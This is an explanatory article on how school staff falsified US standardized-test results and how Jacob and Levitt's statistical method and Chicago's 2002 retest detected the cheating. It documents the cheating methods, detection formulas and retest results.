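# Retesting classrooms to detect teacher cheating on standardized exams

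## High-stakes school tests and the ways staff could alter the results

Teacher cheating is the falsifying of test results by school staff, including principals, counselors and testing coordinators as well as classroom teachers. It became a public concern in the United States as states and cities began to reward or punish schools, staff and pupils based on their scores on standardized exams. Exams with such consequences are called high-stakes tests. In Atlanta, probably the best-known case, 82 educators in 30 schools confessed to improperly raising scores on the 2008–09 state tests, according to GAO's *K-12 Education* (2013), a survey of state testing officials by the audit office of Congress.

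Many cases start with suspicious scores, such as when a class gains two or three years' worth of learning in one year and slips back the next. Good teaching, luck, or someone changing students' answers could each produce part of that pattern. In 2002, the Chicago public schools took the unusually direct step of having outsiders give a second exam to suspected classes and, for comparison, to classes that nobody suspected.

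### How scores came to carry consequences

John Jacob Cannell, a family doctor in West Virginia, gave an early warning. He saw teenagers in seventh grade who read at a third-grade level yet scored well on their school's standardized tests. In *How Public Educators Cheat on Standardized Achievement Tests*, Cannell (1989) writes that he called a test publisher and posed as the superintendent of a small district in southern Virginia. By his account, the saleswoman implied that the district would score above average if it bought one of the "older" tests, and that its scores would rise every year as long as it didn't change tests. Cannell then surveyed the states. By early 1988, all 50 were reporting elementary scores above the national norm, a result the press named after Lake Wobegon, Garrison Keillor's fictional town where all the children are above average.

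Every state could score above the national average because publishers compared pupils with a "norm group" that had taken the test years earlier, without preparation, while schools kept using the same questions year after year. Researchers working for the US Department of Education confirmed the basic finding, though their figures were lower than Cannell's. They found that about 60 percent of elementary pupils scored above the national median in reading and 65 percent in math, while Cannell had put the overall figure at 70 percent.

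The cause of the false gains is still disputed. Cannell blamed lax security and outright cheating, but much of his evidence was letters from teachers, which he conceded were not proof. The rival explanation is that pressure for scores led teachers to teach to the test. A later essay, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, proposes comparing the gains under tighter and looser security. If high stakes alone produced the false gains, they should be no larger where security was looser.

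In the 1980s the pressure on staff came largely through newspapers, school boards and superintendents' contracts. Chicago made that pressure formal in 1996. Until then, the city had used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and math, mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. Hendrie (1996) reported in *109 Chicago Schools Put on Academic Probation* that the district put 109 of its 557 schools on probation that October. At each of these schools, at least 85 percent of pupils read below grade level. A school could not leave probation until 15 percent of its pupils read at grade level, and if it failed to improve, officials could fire its staff or close it.

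The district also ended "social promotion", the practice of moving pupils up a grade regardless of what they had learned. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade now needed minimum Iowa scores in reading and math, and those who scored lower had to attend a summer program, according to the UChicago Consortium, a research group that studied the policy.

California spent $100 million a year on bonuses for schools. Those with the greatest gains between 1999 and 2000 earned $25,000 for every full-time certified employee, and two lower tiers earned $10,000 and $5,000. Individual teachers could receive much less. Archer (2001) found in *Smaller-Than-Expected Bonuses Anger Some L.A. Teachers* that Los Angeles divided the money according to salary, and that one junior teacher who had counted on $10,000 later expected $2,000 to $3,000. Education Week (2002) reported that by October 2002 the state had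 run short of money and withheld that year's awards.

Then the whole country followed. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which became law in January 2002, required every state to test reading and math each year in grades 3 to 8, as the Congressional Research Service's *K-12 Education* summarizes it. The penalties, in the U.S. Code's *Academic assessment and local educational agency and school improvement* (2010), rose in steps for schools that took federal money for poor pupils:

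- After two years of missed targets, the district had to offer pupils a transfer to another school.
- After two more, it had to take "corrective action", and one of the options was to replace the staff it held responsible.
- After a further year it had to plan a restructuring, which could mean replacing most of the staff or handing the school to a charter operator, a private company or the state.

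States added their own incentives. In GAO's survey, which counts Washington, DC as a state, 24 states gave awards or recognition for test scores, 24 tied scores to educators' evaluations, and nine tied them to promotions. In 2015, Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that relaxed many of the requirements but kept the annual tests (Education Week, 2025). In June 2026, Indiana received federal permission to base only 10 percent of a high school's rating on standardized tests, the first waiver of its kind from the current administration, according to Stone and Sawchuk (2026), in *Trump Admin. Issues Broadest Waiver Yet on School Accountability, Funding*. The waiver does not change how elementary and middle schools are rated.

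Some evidence suggests that the stakes themselves drove cheating. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who devised a method for finding suspicious classrooms in Chicago's data, estimated in Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* that the probation rule raised the likelihood of cheating in low-scoring classrooms by about 29 percent, and the promotion rule by about 43 percent. High-scoring classrooms, which had little to fear from either rule, showed no significant change. The threat of being dissolved seems to have been enough to encourage cheating, since Chicago had not dissolved any elementary school on probation in the years they studied.

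### The path of an answer sheet

School staff with a stake in the scores on paper exams also had custody of the answer sheets. *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt's 2003 study of the Chicago schools, gives the fullest account of how staff handled the exams.

Schools received the exam booklets one to two weeks before testing began in early May. The principal or the school's test coordinator, often a counselor or administrator, had to keep them secure. Testing took a week. Each section had 30 to 60 multiple-choice questions and a time limit of 30 to 75 minutes, and pupils marked their answers in pencil on a separate sheet. Third-grade teachers could give the exam to their own pupils, while other teachers swapped classes.

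Staff then collected the answer sheets and "cleaned" them by erasing stray pencil marks, removing dirt and darkening faint answers, presumably so that the scanner would read them. At the end of the week the coordinator took everything to the district's central office, where a machine scanned the sheets. The score was the number of correct answers, converted to a grade level, with no penalty for guessing.

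Chicago school staff could read the questions for a week or more before the exam, supervised the exam itself, and were instructed to clean the completed answer sheets with an eraser afterward. *Chicago Cheating?*, published by FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing, described the cleaning rule as "a virtual invitation to 'fix' mistakes". Education Next's *Cheating to the Test* recounts a similar practice elsewhere. A group of Midwestern superintendents chuckled over drinks about screening answer sheets for stray marks, which one of them later explained included wrong answers.

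Questions could also leak from one year to the next. Chicago rotated only three versions of the exam between 1993 and 2000, and school officials acknowledged that a number of teachers kept copies against the rules. Security was often no better elsewhere. Cannell's 1989 survey found only 12 states that sealed their test booklets. More than two decades later, GAO found only six states that barred teachers from supervising their own class during the test.

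Keeping teachers from testing their own pupils may reduce cheating. In Jacob and Levitt's Chicago data, teachers who tested their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to show signs of cheating. Those teachers all taught third grade, though, so something else about that grade could explain part of the difference.

### Ways to cheat, and the traces they leave

Changing answers after the exam leaves the most evidence. Scanners can detect erased pencil marks. Pupils sometimes change right answers to wrong ones, but cheating staff almost always change wrong answers to right ones, which is why investigators count erasures. The quickest method is to fill in the same consecutive questions for many pupils, which leaves identical blocks of answers on their tests. Because the pupils have learned nothing extra, their scores tend to fall the following year.

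A milder way to alter results is to fill in answers that pupils left blank. Jacob and Levitt found many classrooms where almost every pupil's sheet ended in a long string of the same letter. They left these strings out of their count of cheating, partly because a teacher could say the class had followed advice never to leave a blank.

Staff can help pupils during the exam in ways that range from reading out the answers to suggesting that a pupil look again at a particular question. Because the pupils mark their own answer sheets, there may be no erasures. One New York City teacher had pupils write their answers on scrap paper, corrected them, and only then let the class fill in the official sheets. Such help may produce matching answers across the class, and pupils can also report it. Eleven former pupils of the Costano School in East Palo Alto, California, told a newspaper about improper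 help from their teachers.

Teaching from a copied test happens before the exam, so the answer sheets show no signs of tampering. The only clue may be an unusually large gain in scores. Bandini Elementary in San Pedro, California, came under suspicion when its reading scores jumped from the 5th percentile to the 94th in a year. Coaching on only a few questions is harder to detect. Cannell quotes a former Baltimore teacher whose principal used the morning announcements to explain the word "chat", which was on that year's vocabulary test. Pupils coached this way have learned particular questions, so the gain should disappear on a different version of the exam. As Cannell pointed out, a retest with the original questions would not detect the cheating.

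Giving pupils extra time leaves almost no trace in their answers. They finish more questions and leave fewer blanks, as a quick class would, and Jacob and Levitt expected their method to miss this kind of cheating. The evidence comes mostly from asking teachers. In a 1991 survey of two districts, 20 percent of respondents said that teachers in their school gave extra time "frequently" or "often", and 23 percent said teachers often gave hints. These are impressions of other people's conduct and a poor guide to the true rate, but they suggest that the least visible methods were not rare.

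Staff can also raise an average score without changing any answers. In 1999, administrators in Austin, Texas, entered wrong identification numbers on the answer sheets of low-scoring pupils, which voided those scores. This kind of manipulation is visible in enrollment records but not in the answers.

### Inflated scores without cheating

A score can overstate what pupils know even when nobody has broken a rule. Suppose a state's math test asks every year about the area of rectangles and never about triangles. A teacher who notices will drop triangles, and the class will do better on the test without knowing more geometry. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz explained in Education Week (2008) that teachers can inflate scores this way only if they can predict something about the coming test, which they usually can. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test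 Scores* that matching the test closely to the curriculum does not solve the problem, because teachers can still neglect important material that rarely comes up.

Schools can also choose which pupils to focus on. Chicago's probation rule counted the share of pupils reading at or above the national norm. As The Chicago Reporter observed when the rule was new, the easiest legal way off probation was therefore to concentrate on pupils just below the norm rather than on the weakest readers.

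*Cheating to the Test* defines cheating as any action that violates the rules for administering a test. This definition is workable but not precise. In a 1991 survey, 36 percent of California teachers thought it appropriate to let pupils practice on the current form of the test. Ohio, by contrast, has outlawed any practice that raises scores without raising achievement, a rule that, read strictly, would prohibit much ordinary test preparation.

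An inflated score alone is not grounds for suspicion, because drilling students on a familiar test format can also raise scores. If students take another version of the same exam a few weeks later, they should keep most of the gains from drilling but will lose any that came from a teacher filling in answers.

### Four statistical terms

Investigators with thousands of classrooms to monitor need a way to choose which to examine. A flag is a statistical signal that a classroom or school deserves a closer look, not a finding of guilt.

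*Standard deviation* measures how widely values spread around their average. Suppose the classes in a district average 30 erasures each, with a standard deviation of 10. If the counts follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of classes fall between 20 and 40, and a class with 60 is three standard deviations above the average. In the 1980s, California officials examined answer booklets by hand when the erasures were more than two standard deviations above normal.

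A *false positive* is an honest classroom that the method flags. If results follow a bell curve, about 23 of every 1,000 honest classrooms will be more than two standard deviations above the average by chance.

The *base rate* is the share of all classrooms where cheating occurred. Jacob and Levitt estimated that it was at least 4 to 5 percent each year in Chicago's elementary schools. Suppose cheating occurred in 50 of 1,000 classrooms, and a method detects four-fifths of those cases. It flags 40 classrooms where cheating occurred and about 22 where it didn't, so roughly two-thirds of the flags are correct. If cheating occurred in only 10 classrooms, the same method would flag eight of them and about 23 honest ones, and about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

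*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an extreme score to be followed by a more ordinary one. A pupil who guesses at 20 questions with four choices each will get about five right on average. If the pupil gets ten right by luck this time, the best forecast for next time is still five. A district that retests only the classes with the biggest gains will therefore tend to see scores fall even if every teacher is honest. To judge how much of a fall is normal, it needs to compare them with classes that had similar gains and honest teachers.

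GAO found that 37 states ran formal statistical checks for cheating in 2011–12, but it cautioned that such checks alone cannot verify whether cheating occurred. A district with a flagged classroom therefore needs more evidence to decide whether to clear the class, void its scores or end someone's career. AI developers are in a similar position to schools because they often test their own models and report the scores. An outsider who doubts one of those scores has much the same problem as the district.

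## Score jumps and odd answer patterns: the Chicago detection method

Cheating by staff can make a class's scores jump and then fall back, and it can make pupils' answers unusually similar. Each sign can also have an innocent cause. Pupils may have a lucky day, or they may answer alike because their teacher spent three months on fractions. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt relied on the fact that the innocent causes of one sign seldom produce the other. Their method measures each sign separately, then counts how many more classrooms show both than would be expected by chance.

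### The records

The Chicago district supplied every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the Iowa Test from 1993 to 2000, in reading and in three sections of math, along with each pupil's earlier and later scores, age, sex, race and eligibility for free lunch. The data covered about 1,000 classrooms per grade per year, or more than 40,000 classroom-years (one class in one year). The method requires scores from the year before and the year after, so Jacob and Levitt left out eighth grade, which had no Iowa Test the following year, and dropped roughly a quarter of the other pupils because a score was missing. They also dropped classes with fewer than ten remaining pupils, which were too small for answer patterns to mean much.

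The researchers never saw the answer sheets, so they couldn't count erasures or tell a teacher who changed students' answers from one who read the correct answers aloud. The records also identified classrooms but not teachers, which made it impossible to follow a teacher from year to year.

Two real classrooms that took the same test show what the method looks for. In the suspected class, the average score rose from 4.1 to 5.8 grade levels in one year, then slipped to 5.5. More than half the pupils gave the same nine answers in a row, three of them wrong, near the end of the test, where the questions were hard. These pupils' scores rose very sharply and then fell, while the few other pupils progressed normally. The other class's average rose from 4.2 to 5.1 to 6.0, and its most unusual block was six answers shared by two pupils.

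### Measuring the rise and fall

For each class, Jacob and Levitt took the pupils' average gain since the previous year and ranked it against all other classes in the same grade, subject and year. A rank of 0.98 means a bigger gain than 98 percent of classes. They then followed the same pupils into the next year, when most had scattered to different rooms, and ranked the gain they made there. One formula combines the two ranks:

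SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks at 0.98 this year and 0.05 the next has a first term of 0.98², or 0.96, and a second term of (1 − 0.05)², or 0.90, for a total of 1.86 out of a possible 2. If the same pupils had ranked at 0.60 the next year, the second term would be 0.16 and the total 1.12. That looks more like good teaching, since the pupils kept what they had gained and went on learning at a normal pace. A class that ranks at 0.50 in both years totals 0.50.

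Squaring gives extra weight to the extremes. Raising this year's rank from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.11 to the total, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.18. More elaborate versions, such as one that predicts each pupil's gain from past scores and background, gave similar results.

A high SCORE is weak evidence on its own, because regression to the mean will give some honest classes a high SCORE too. Students' answer patterns are also needed to help distinguish these classes from those where cheating occurred.

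### Measuring odd answers

To identify odd answers, Jacob and Levitt estimated what each pupil would normally have chosen, using a multinomial logit, a standard statistical model for choices among several options. For each question, the model uses the answers of similar pupils across the city to estimate the chance that a given pupil picks A, B, C or D. "Similar" includes having similar scores in the following year as well as in the past. Including the following year's scores protects good teachers because pupils who really learned more will tend to do well that year too, so the model assigns a higher probability to their correct answers on the current test.

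The simplest of the four measures finds the least likely block of identical answers. If a pupil has a one-in-three chance of giving each of five particular answers, the chance of giving all five is 1 in 243, and the chance that four such pupils all do so is about 1 in 3.5 billion. A computer repeats this calculation for every run of three to seven questions and keeps the smallest probability it finds in each class. Fifteen weak pupils who all get the last five questions right will stand out, but ten bright pupils who all get the first five right will not, because the first questions are usually easy.

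Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that pupils answer independently, which is false for children who share a teacher. Jacob and Levitt accept the error because they only compare classes with one another. The error distorts that comparison only if honest classes differ in how alike their pupils' answers are, which they presumably do somewhat.

Overall correlation is a broader measure of how alike the answers are. Suppose 20 pupils each have a one-in-four chance of choosing each option, and all 20 choose B. Then B has 15 more pupils than expected, and A, C and D each have five fewer. Squaring these differences, adding them and dividing by the number of pupils gives (225 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 20 = 15, compared with an average of 0.75 by chance alone. The measure averages this figure over all the questions.

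The third measure, uneven correlation, is the variance of the same figure across questions. A class may answer alike throughout the test just because everyone had the same lessons. But staff who change answers usually do so on only some questions, so those answers will match closely while the rest look ordinary.

The last measure picks out pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. It compares each pupil with everyone in the city who took the same test and got the same total score. If a pupil correctly answers a question that only 10 percent of that group got right, the difference is 0.9, which adds 0.81 when squared. A correct answer to a question that 90 percent got right adds only 0.01. Jacob and Levitt add up the squared differences for all the questions, subtract the average for pupils with that total score, then sum the results over the class.

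They rank each class on all four measures and again add the squares:

ANSWERS = (rank on identical blocks)² + (rank on overall correlation)² + (rank on uneven correlation)² + (rank on hard right, easy wrong)²

The suspected classroom described above ranked at about 0.99 on every measure, for a combined score of 3.92 out of a possible 4. The ordinary one ranked at 0.43, 0.49, 0.32 and 0.17, for a combined score of 0.56.

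There is no theoretical reason to give the four measures equal weight. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, called the choice of squared ranks somewhat arbitrary. Chicago's retests that year suggested that the most weight should go to the measure of students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Identical blocks of answers, the most visually striking sign of cheating, were a fairly poor predictor.

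### From odd classrooms to a rate of cheating

Some honest classes will be extreme on both SCORE and ANSWERS by chance. To estimate how many, Jacob and Levitt looked at the part of the data where they expected little cheating. They sorted the classes by how suspicious their answers were and calculated the share of each group with a SCORE in the top 5 percent. That share was 2.3 percent in the least suspicious quarter, 2.8 percent in the next, and 3.8 percent between the 50th and 75th percentiles. So the two signs were only weakly related over most of the range. The share rose steeply among the classes with the most suspicious answers.

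They took classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles as their guide to honest classes, extrapolated that pattern to the tail, and counted the excess as cheating. Under the strictest cutoffs, a class was extreme on a measure if it ranked in the top 5 percent. Of the classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles on ANSWERS, 3.8 percent had an extreme SCORE. Of those between the 50th and 75th percentiles on SCORE, 2.6 percent had extreme ANSWERS. Multiplying these rates gives roughly 0.001, so about 1 honest class in 1,000 should be extreme on both measures. In Chicago, about 12 in 1,000 were. The excess, about 11 in 1,000, is the estimated share of classes where staff cheated.

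Jacob and Levitt repeated the calculation with cutoffs at the top 5, 10 and 20 percent on each measure. The estimates of cheating ranged from 1.1 to 2.1 percent of classrooms on any one subject test, which is somewhat reassuring given how much the cutoffs differ. The cutoff matters much more for judging a particular class. On these figures, staff would have cheated in about nine in ten of the classes in the top 5 percent on both measures, but in fewer than half of those in the top 20 percent on both.

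Cheating occurred on at least one of the four tests in an estimated 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms, or around 200 a year. That is less than four times the rate for a single test because the same classrooms tended to look suspicious in several subjects. The highest rate was in third-grade reading, at 2.4 percent with the strictest cutoffs, compared with 0.6 percent in seventh grade. The middle section of the math exam had the lowest rates. Jacob and Levitt suggest this may be because its answers were in the middle of the sheet and were harder to change quickly.

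### What could go wrong

The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that cheating makes both signs more likely. This fails when a teacher gives students extra time, or when next year's teacher also cheats and the scores never fall back. The method then undercounts cheating, because the missed classes are absent from the tail and some land in the middle of the range, where they inflate the rate that is supposed to represent honest classes.

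The second assumption is that classes where staff cheated would otherwise have looked like the rest. If their scores would have been erratic anyway, some of the excess isn't due to cheating, and the method overcounts cheating. It can also undercount. If the pupils would have learned unusually little, as might happen with a weak teacher, even doctored scores may not show a big jump, and the method will then miss the class.

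The third assumption is that the weak correlation between erratic scores and odd answers in honest classes stays the same in the tail, where answers are oddest. If honest classes with very odd answers also tend to have erratic scores, the method counts them as cheating and the estimate is too high. This assumption is the most worrying because nobody can observe what the tail would look like without cheating.

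In one of several tests of the method, Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classrooms and ran the same calculation. The estimated rate of cheating was slightly below zero, so the formulas don't create the appearance of cheating by themselves. But shuffling also removes everything that real classmates honestly share, including their teacher, so this test can't rule out unusual but honest teaching as the cause of suspicious results in real classrooms.

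A second check tests whether the matching answers could have come from heavy teaching of one topic. If a class had spent months on fractions, its pupils' answers should match most closely on fraction questions. In the math results, the matching answers in flagged classes were no more concentrated on one skill than those in other classes. The check works less well for reading, where the questions about a passage are printed together. A long unit on the Underground Railroad could produce the same cluster of correct answers as cheating on a passage about it, though after such a unit there would be no obvious reason for the pupils' scores to drop the next year.

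The most persuasive check was whether large gains lasted. Jacob and Levitt took the tenth of classes with the biggest gains, this time without using the following year's scores to select them. Pupils kept 81 percent of their extra gain through the next year in classes with ordinary answer patterns, compared with 13 percent in classes whose patterns were among the most suspicious 1 percent. This difference makes good teaching a poor explanation for the large gains in the suspicious classes.

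Copying among pupils doesn't explain the results well either. Pupils who copy one year would probably copy again, but those in a suspicious block one year were hardly more likely than others to be in one the next (the correlation was about 0.01). The flags instead clustered by classroom. A class flagged in three subjects was more than 50 times as likely to be flagged in the fourth as a class flagged in none of those three, and a classroom flagged one year was more likely to be flagged in the same subject the next.

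All this evidence is indirect. A later paper, *Counting Rotten Apples* (Battistin, De Nadai and Vuri, 2017), allows for errors in similar flags in Italian elementary schools and uses randomly assigned outside monitors to put limits on those errors.

### Trying the method on invented cheating

To see how much cheating the method would miss, Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating in fifth-grade results from 1993, before the stakes rose, by altering the answers of one classroom at a time. They corrected a block of consecutive questions for randomly chosen pupils in the crude version and scattered the corrections in a more careful one. They also simulated the effect of a very good teacher, whose pupils improved on the easiest questions they had been missing and kept 80 percent of the gain the following year. The table gives the percentage of altered classrooms that landed in the top 5 percent on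 both SCORE and ANSWERS.

| Answers improved per pupil | Share of class | Crude cheating | Careful cheating | Good teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A quarter | 4.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 6 | Half | 54.0% | 33.8% | 2.6% |
| 6 | All | 87.3% | 86.1% | 17.0% |
| 9 | All | 89.5% | 91.4% | 37.5% |

The method often misses moderate cheating. It catches a teacher who corrects three answers for a quarter of the class only 4 percent of the time, and about 1 percent of the unaltered classrooms already exceeded both cutoffs. When a teacher corrects six answers for half the class, the method still misses more than 40 percent of cases. Classroom scores vary so much from year to year that cheating can substantially raise the scores of a class that would have done poorly without making them look unusual. This is the main reason to read the 4 to 5 percent figure as a minimum.

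In the published paper, the method falsely flags about 2 percent (2.6 percent in the fuller table above) of honest teachers who raise half the class by six questions, an average gain of more than half a grade level. But it flags more than a third of honest teachers who raise the whole class by nine questions, a gain of well over two grade levels in a year. Jacob and Levitt saw gains that large in roughly one classroom in 1,000. If a district meant to discipline people, they suggested also requiring that most of the gain disappear the following year, which would spare more good teachers but miss more cheating.

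These false-positive rates depend on how the simulation models a good teacher. The simulated teacher improves pupils' work in the most natural order, from easier questions to harder ones. A real teacher with an unusual syllabus might look more suspicious.

### After the stakes rose in 1996

Jacob and Levitt marked each classroom in each year as flagged or not, then tested whether flags became more common when Chicago introduced school probation and ended social promotion. Neither policy had a statistically significant effect on average across all classrooms. But for a class one standard deviation below the average in prior achievement, probation raised the chance of a flag by 0.43 percentage points, and ending social promotion raised it by 0.65 percentage points.

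Those are increases of 39 and 59 percent over the overall rate of 1.1 percent. The lower figures in Education Next, 29 and 43 percent, imply a baseline of about 1.5 percent, which would make sense if the baseline was the higher rate among low-scoring classes.

The evidence on probation is stronger than the evidence on the promotion rule. The Chicago Reporter, describing an earlier stage of the research, reported that cheating on the reading test rose 75 percent in the spring after probation began. Cheating in math, which didn't count toward probation, did not increase. That difference is hard to explain unless staff were responding to probation. The promotion rule seemed to have little effect in that early analysis, but in the published paper its effect is larger than that of probation.

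The promotion rule could also produce part of the pattern without cheating. A struggling class might work unusually hard for the test that decided promotion and then ease off in the next grade, where the rule didn't apply. That would raise its SCORE, but it wouldn't explain odd answers, and a flag requires both.

The choice of pupils also fits the incentives. Jacob and Levitt estimated that staff in the flagged classrooms were about 6 percentage points more likely to cheat for pupils who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally than for those in the top half. A few extra correct answers could lift the lower-scoring pupils over the national norm used to decide probation. Staff were less likely to cheat for pupils whose scores the district left out of its official results.

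## The Chicago retest of 2002

Jacob and Levitt developed their method on old records, so they could identify suspicious classes but had no way to check their suspicions. In the spring of 2002, the Chicago public schools gave them a chance to do so. They selected classes for a second exam, held under tight security a few weeks after the official one, and predicted which classes' scores would fall. They published the results that December in *Catching Cheating Teachers*.

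### Retests before 2002

For years, the Chicago school district's accountability office had given a second exam each spring to roughly 100 classes as quality control. For most of that time it picked the classes at random, but it also retested any class credibly accused of cheating. In the last few years before the experiment, it switched to picking the classes with the largest gains.

Neither approach found much cheating. Around the time school probation began, The Chicago Reporter wrote that the district had retested 117 seventh-grade and 25 eighth-grade classes the year before, and that only a handful had scored much lower on the retest. Choosing classes by their gains also kept selecting good teachers. Philip Hansen, the district's chief accountability officer, told The Chicago Reporter in 2001 about an irate letter from a principal. The district had retested the same teacher's class three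 years in a row, and each time the pupils had confirmed their high scores. Hansen wrote back to apologize.

A lower score on the retest was also hard to interpret. Hansen said that pupils rarely did as well the second time, partly because the retest didn't count and partly because the strangers giving it made them nervous. The district therefore pursued only the most extreme drops. Its staff compared each pupil's answers to similar questions on the two tests, looked for erasures, and sent investigators to interview people at the school. Even then, according to the school board's chief attorney, proving that a teacher had cheated usually required an eyewitness.

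Discipline was rare. Jacob and Levitt knew of one case in the previous decade, while the attorney could recall two. In 1996, the district briefly suspended the principal and curriculum coordinator of Clay Elementary after finding that teachers there had received copies of the tests. In 2000, it accused two staff members at another school, Carpenter, of ignoring security rules, and the principal resigned before a hearing. Both cases were about test security, and neither required the district to show that someone had changed an answer.

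### Choosing the classes

Arne Duncan, who took charge of the district in 2001, had read the research and invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose which classes to retest next. In an interview for Freakonomics, Levitt recalls that he asked to retest some classes nobody suspected along with the suspicious ones, and that Duncan agreed at once. The budget allowed for at most 120 classes.

The researchers' full method looks for a large gain followed by a poor result the next year. They could not use it in May 2002 because the next exam was a year away, so they chose classes using only the gain since 2001 and how odd the answers were. The retest then served as a substitute for the next year's exam, showing within weeks whether a gain would last.

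The drawback of this shortcut was that a large gain from good teaching looks much like one from cheating in the year it happens. Selecting on gains therefore favored classes whose pupils really had learned a lot, and Jacob and Levitt expected their false positives to be concentrated in those classes.

They sorted the classes into five groups and made a prediction for each:

| Group | Unusually large gain? | Odd answers? | Predicted result | Classes retested |
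|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and odd answers | Yes | Yes | Large drop | 51 |
| Odd answers only | No | Yes | Large drop | 21 |
| Tips | Varied | Varied | Large drop if the tip was right | 4 |
| Gains only | Yes | No | Little change | 17 |
| Random | No | No | Little change | 24 |

Jacob and Levitt suspected that the "odd answers only" classes had bad teachers who had taught so little that even cheating produced only an ordinary gain. The tips were anonymous complaints to the district about four classes, none of which would otherwise have qualified as suspicious. The last two groups were the comparison classrooms. The "gains only" classes probably had good teachers, although some might have cheated in ways that leave no odd answers.

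The researchers drew the random group from the classes left after they had chosen those for the other groups. It shows how ordinary, unsuspected classes perform on a retest, but it isn't a random sample of the whole district.

The boundaries between the groups were loose. A class's answers generally had to rank in the top few percent for oddness on at least one subject test to count as odd, and its gains had to rank in the top few percent to count as large. But Jacob and Levitt sometimes relaxed these cutoffs when several subjects looked suspicious. They also added some classes from schools where others had qualified, in order to detect schoolwide cheating. The experiment therefore tested the researchers' judgment along with their formulas, and its success rate is not that of an exact rule another district could copy.

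District staff chose which classes to retest from a list the researchers gave them. The list was not ranked by suspicion and had 68 classes with gains and odd answers, 36 with odd answers only and 25 with gains only. Principals at heavily targeted schools objected, so the staff limited how many classes they retested in any one school. In a few cases, principals and parents refused the retest. Schools where teachers had cheated had more reason to refuse, which would make the experiment understate the cheating, but so did honest schools that were tired of being under suspicion, and nobody knows which kind was more common among the refusals.

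### The second exam

The retest took place three to four weeks after the official exam. Specially trained staff from the accountability office gave it and closely guarded the answer sheets. This removed the main opportunities school staff had to cheat on the original exam.

The pupils took a different version of the Iowa Test, so memorizing the answers to the first one wouldn't have helped them. But Jacob and Levitt note in the published study that the district used the same three versions for regular exams, retests, summer school and midyear testing, and that teachers had probably seen each of them several times. If a teacher had drilled a class on old copies of all three, the class might have done well on the retest too.

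The interval was too short for pupils to learn or forget much. A typical pupil gains about 15 standard score points in a school year, so another month of lessons might add a point or two.

The people giving the retest told pupils emphatically that the result would not affect them. It didn't count toward summer school or admission to selective schools, and it didn't go in their records. This was fair to the children, but it also allowed any teacher whose class did badly to say that the pupils hadn't tried.

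To save money, the district didn't give every class every test. Classes suspected of cheating only in math generally skipped the reading test, and the four classes identified by tips took only reading. Each randomly chosen class took either reading or one of the three math sections, which left so few results in each subject that Jacob and Levitt combined the results across subjects.

### What happened to the scores

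The table gives the average results in standard score points. "Gain kept" is the difference between the spring 2001 score and the retest. The figures for the random group combine reading and math.

| Group | Reading: gain since 2001 | Reading: change on retest | Reading: gain kept | Math: gain since 2001 | Math: change on retest | Math: gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and odd answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 | 30.0 | −10.7 | 19.3 |
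| Odd answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 | 6.8 |
| Tips | 26.2 | −6.8 | 19.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gains only | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 | 28.8 | −3.3 | 25.5 |
| Random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classes had gained almost two years' worth of reading in one year, and lost more than a year's worth within weeks. That left them with about the same gain as the random classes. The "gains only" classes, which had also improved far more than average, kept all of their reading gain and most of their math gain.

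In the "odd answers only" group, pupils kept gains of just 7.8 points in reading and 6.8 in math, about half a year's learning. This fits the researchers' guess about bad teachers. It could also reflect cheating the year before, which would have inflated the 2001 scores and made the pupils' real progress since then look too small.

The math results are less clear. The most suspicious classes kept a gain of 19.3 points, more than the citywide average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt attribute this to the missing next-year scores, which made them more likely to select classes with large real gains. It may also be partly because a class suspected of cheating on one math section had to retake all three, so the average includes sections where no cheating was suspected.

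These averages weren't the result of a few extreme classes. The largest drop in reading was 54 points, but more than 80 percent of the classes with gains and odd answers, and almost 60 percent of those with odd answers only, fell by more than seven points. No "gains only" class fell by more than seven, and about a third improved.

Gale, McNally and Pack (2003) write in *An Economic Perspective on Urban Education*, their summary of the conference where Jacob and Levitt presented the work, that nearly all of the roughly seventy suspicious classes had significant drops. This slightly overstates the result, because on the percentages above, scores in about a quarter of the suspected classes that retook reading fell by no more than those in the worst of the "gains only" classes. These suspected classes may have been false positives, or the cheating in them may have been too mild to stand out.

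### Separating the causes of a drop

A class can do worse on a retest for several reasons, and it helps to write them as a sum:

Change in score = loss of inflated points + lower effort + regression to the mean + difference between test versions + noise

Only the first term relates to cheating. The others are lower effort, which Hansen described, and regression to the mean, which is a risk with any class chosen for its large gain, along with test difficulty and noise. One version of a test may be slightly harder than another, and noise includes events such as a stomach bug or a fire drill.

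The random classes help with effort and test versions. They also took an exam that didn't count, from strangers, on a different version, and nobody had picked them for unusual scores. Their average change of −2.3 points estimates the combined effect of those conditions, including any learning in between. Subtracting it from the change in the most suspicious classes gives:

−16.2 − (−2.3) = −13.9

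So those classes lost 13.9 points in reading, nearly a year's learning, beyond what the retest itself would explain. By the same subtraction, the "odd answers only" classes lost 6.5 points and the classes with tips lost 4.5, although there were only four classes with tips, too few to say much about tips in general.

The calculation assumes that the suspected pupils' effort fell by about as much as everyone else's, which could be wrong because nobody measured effort. But pupils would have had to give up in the suspected classes and almost nowhere else, which is hard to believe. The −2.3 benchmark is also rough, because it comes from only 24 classes and mixes two subjects.

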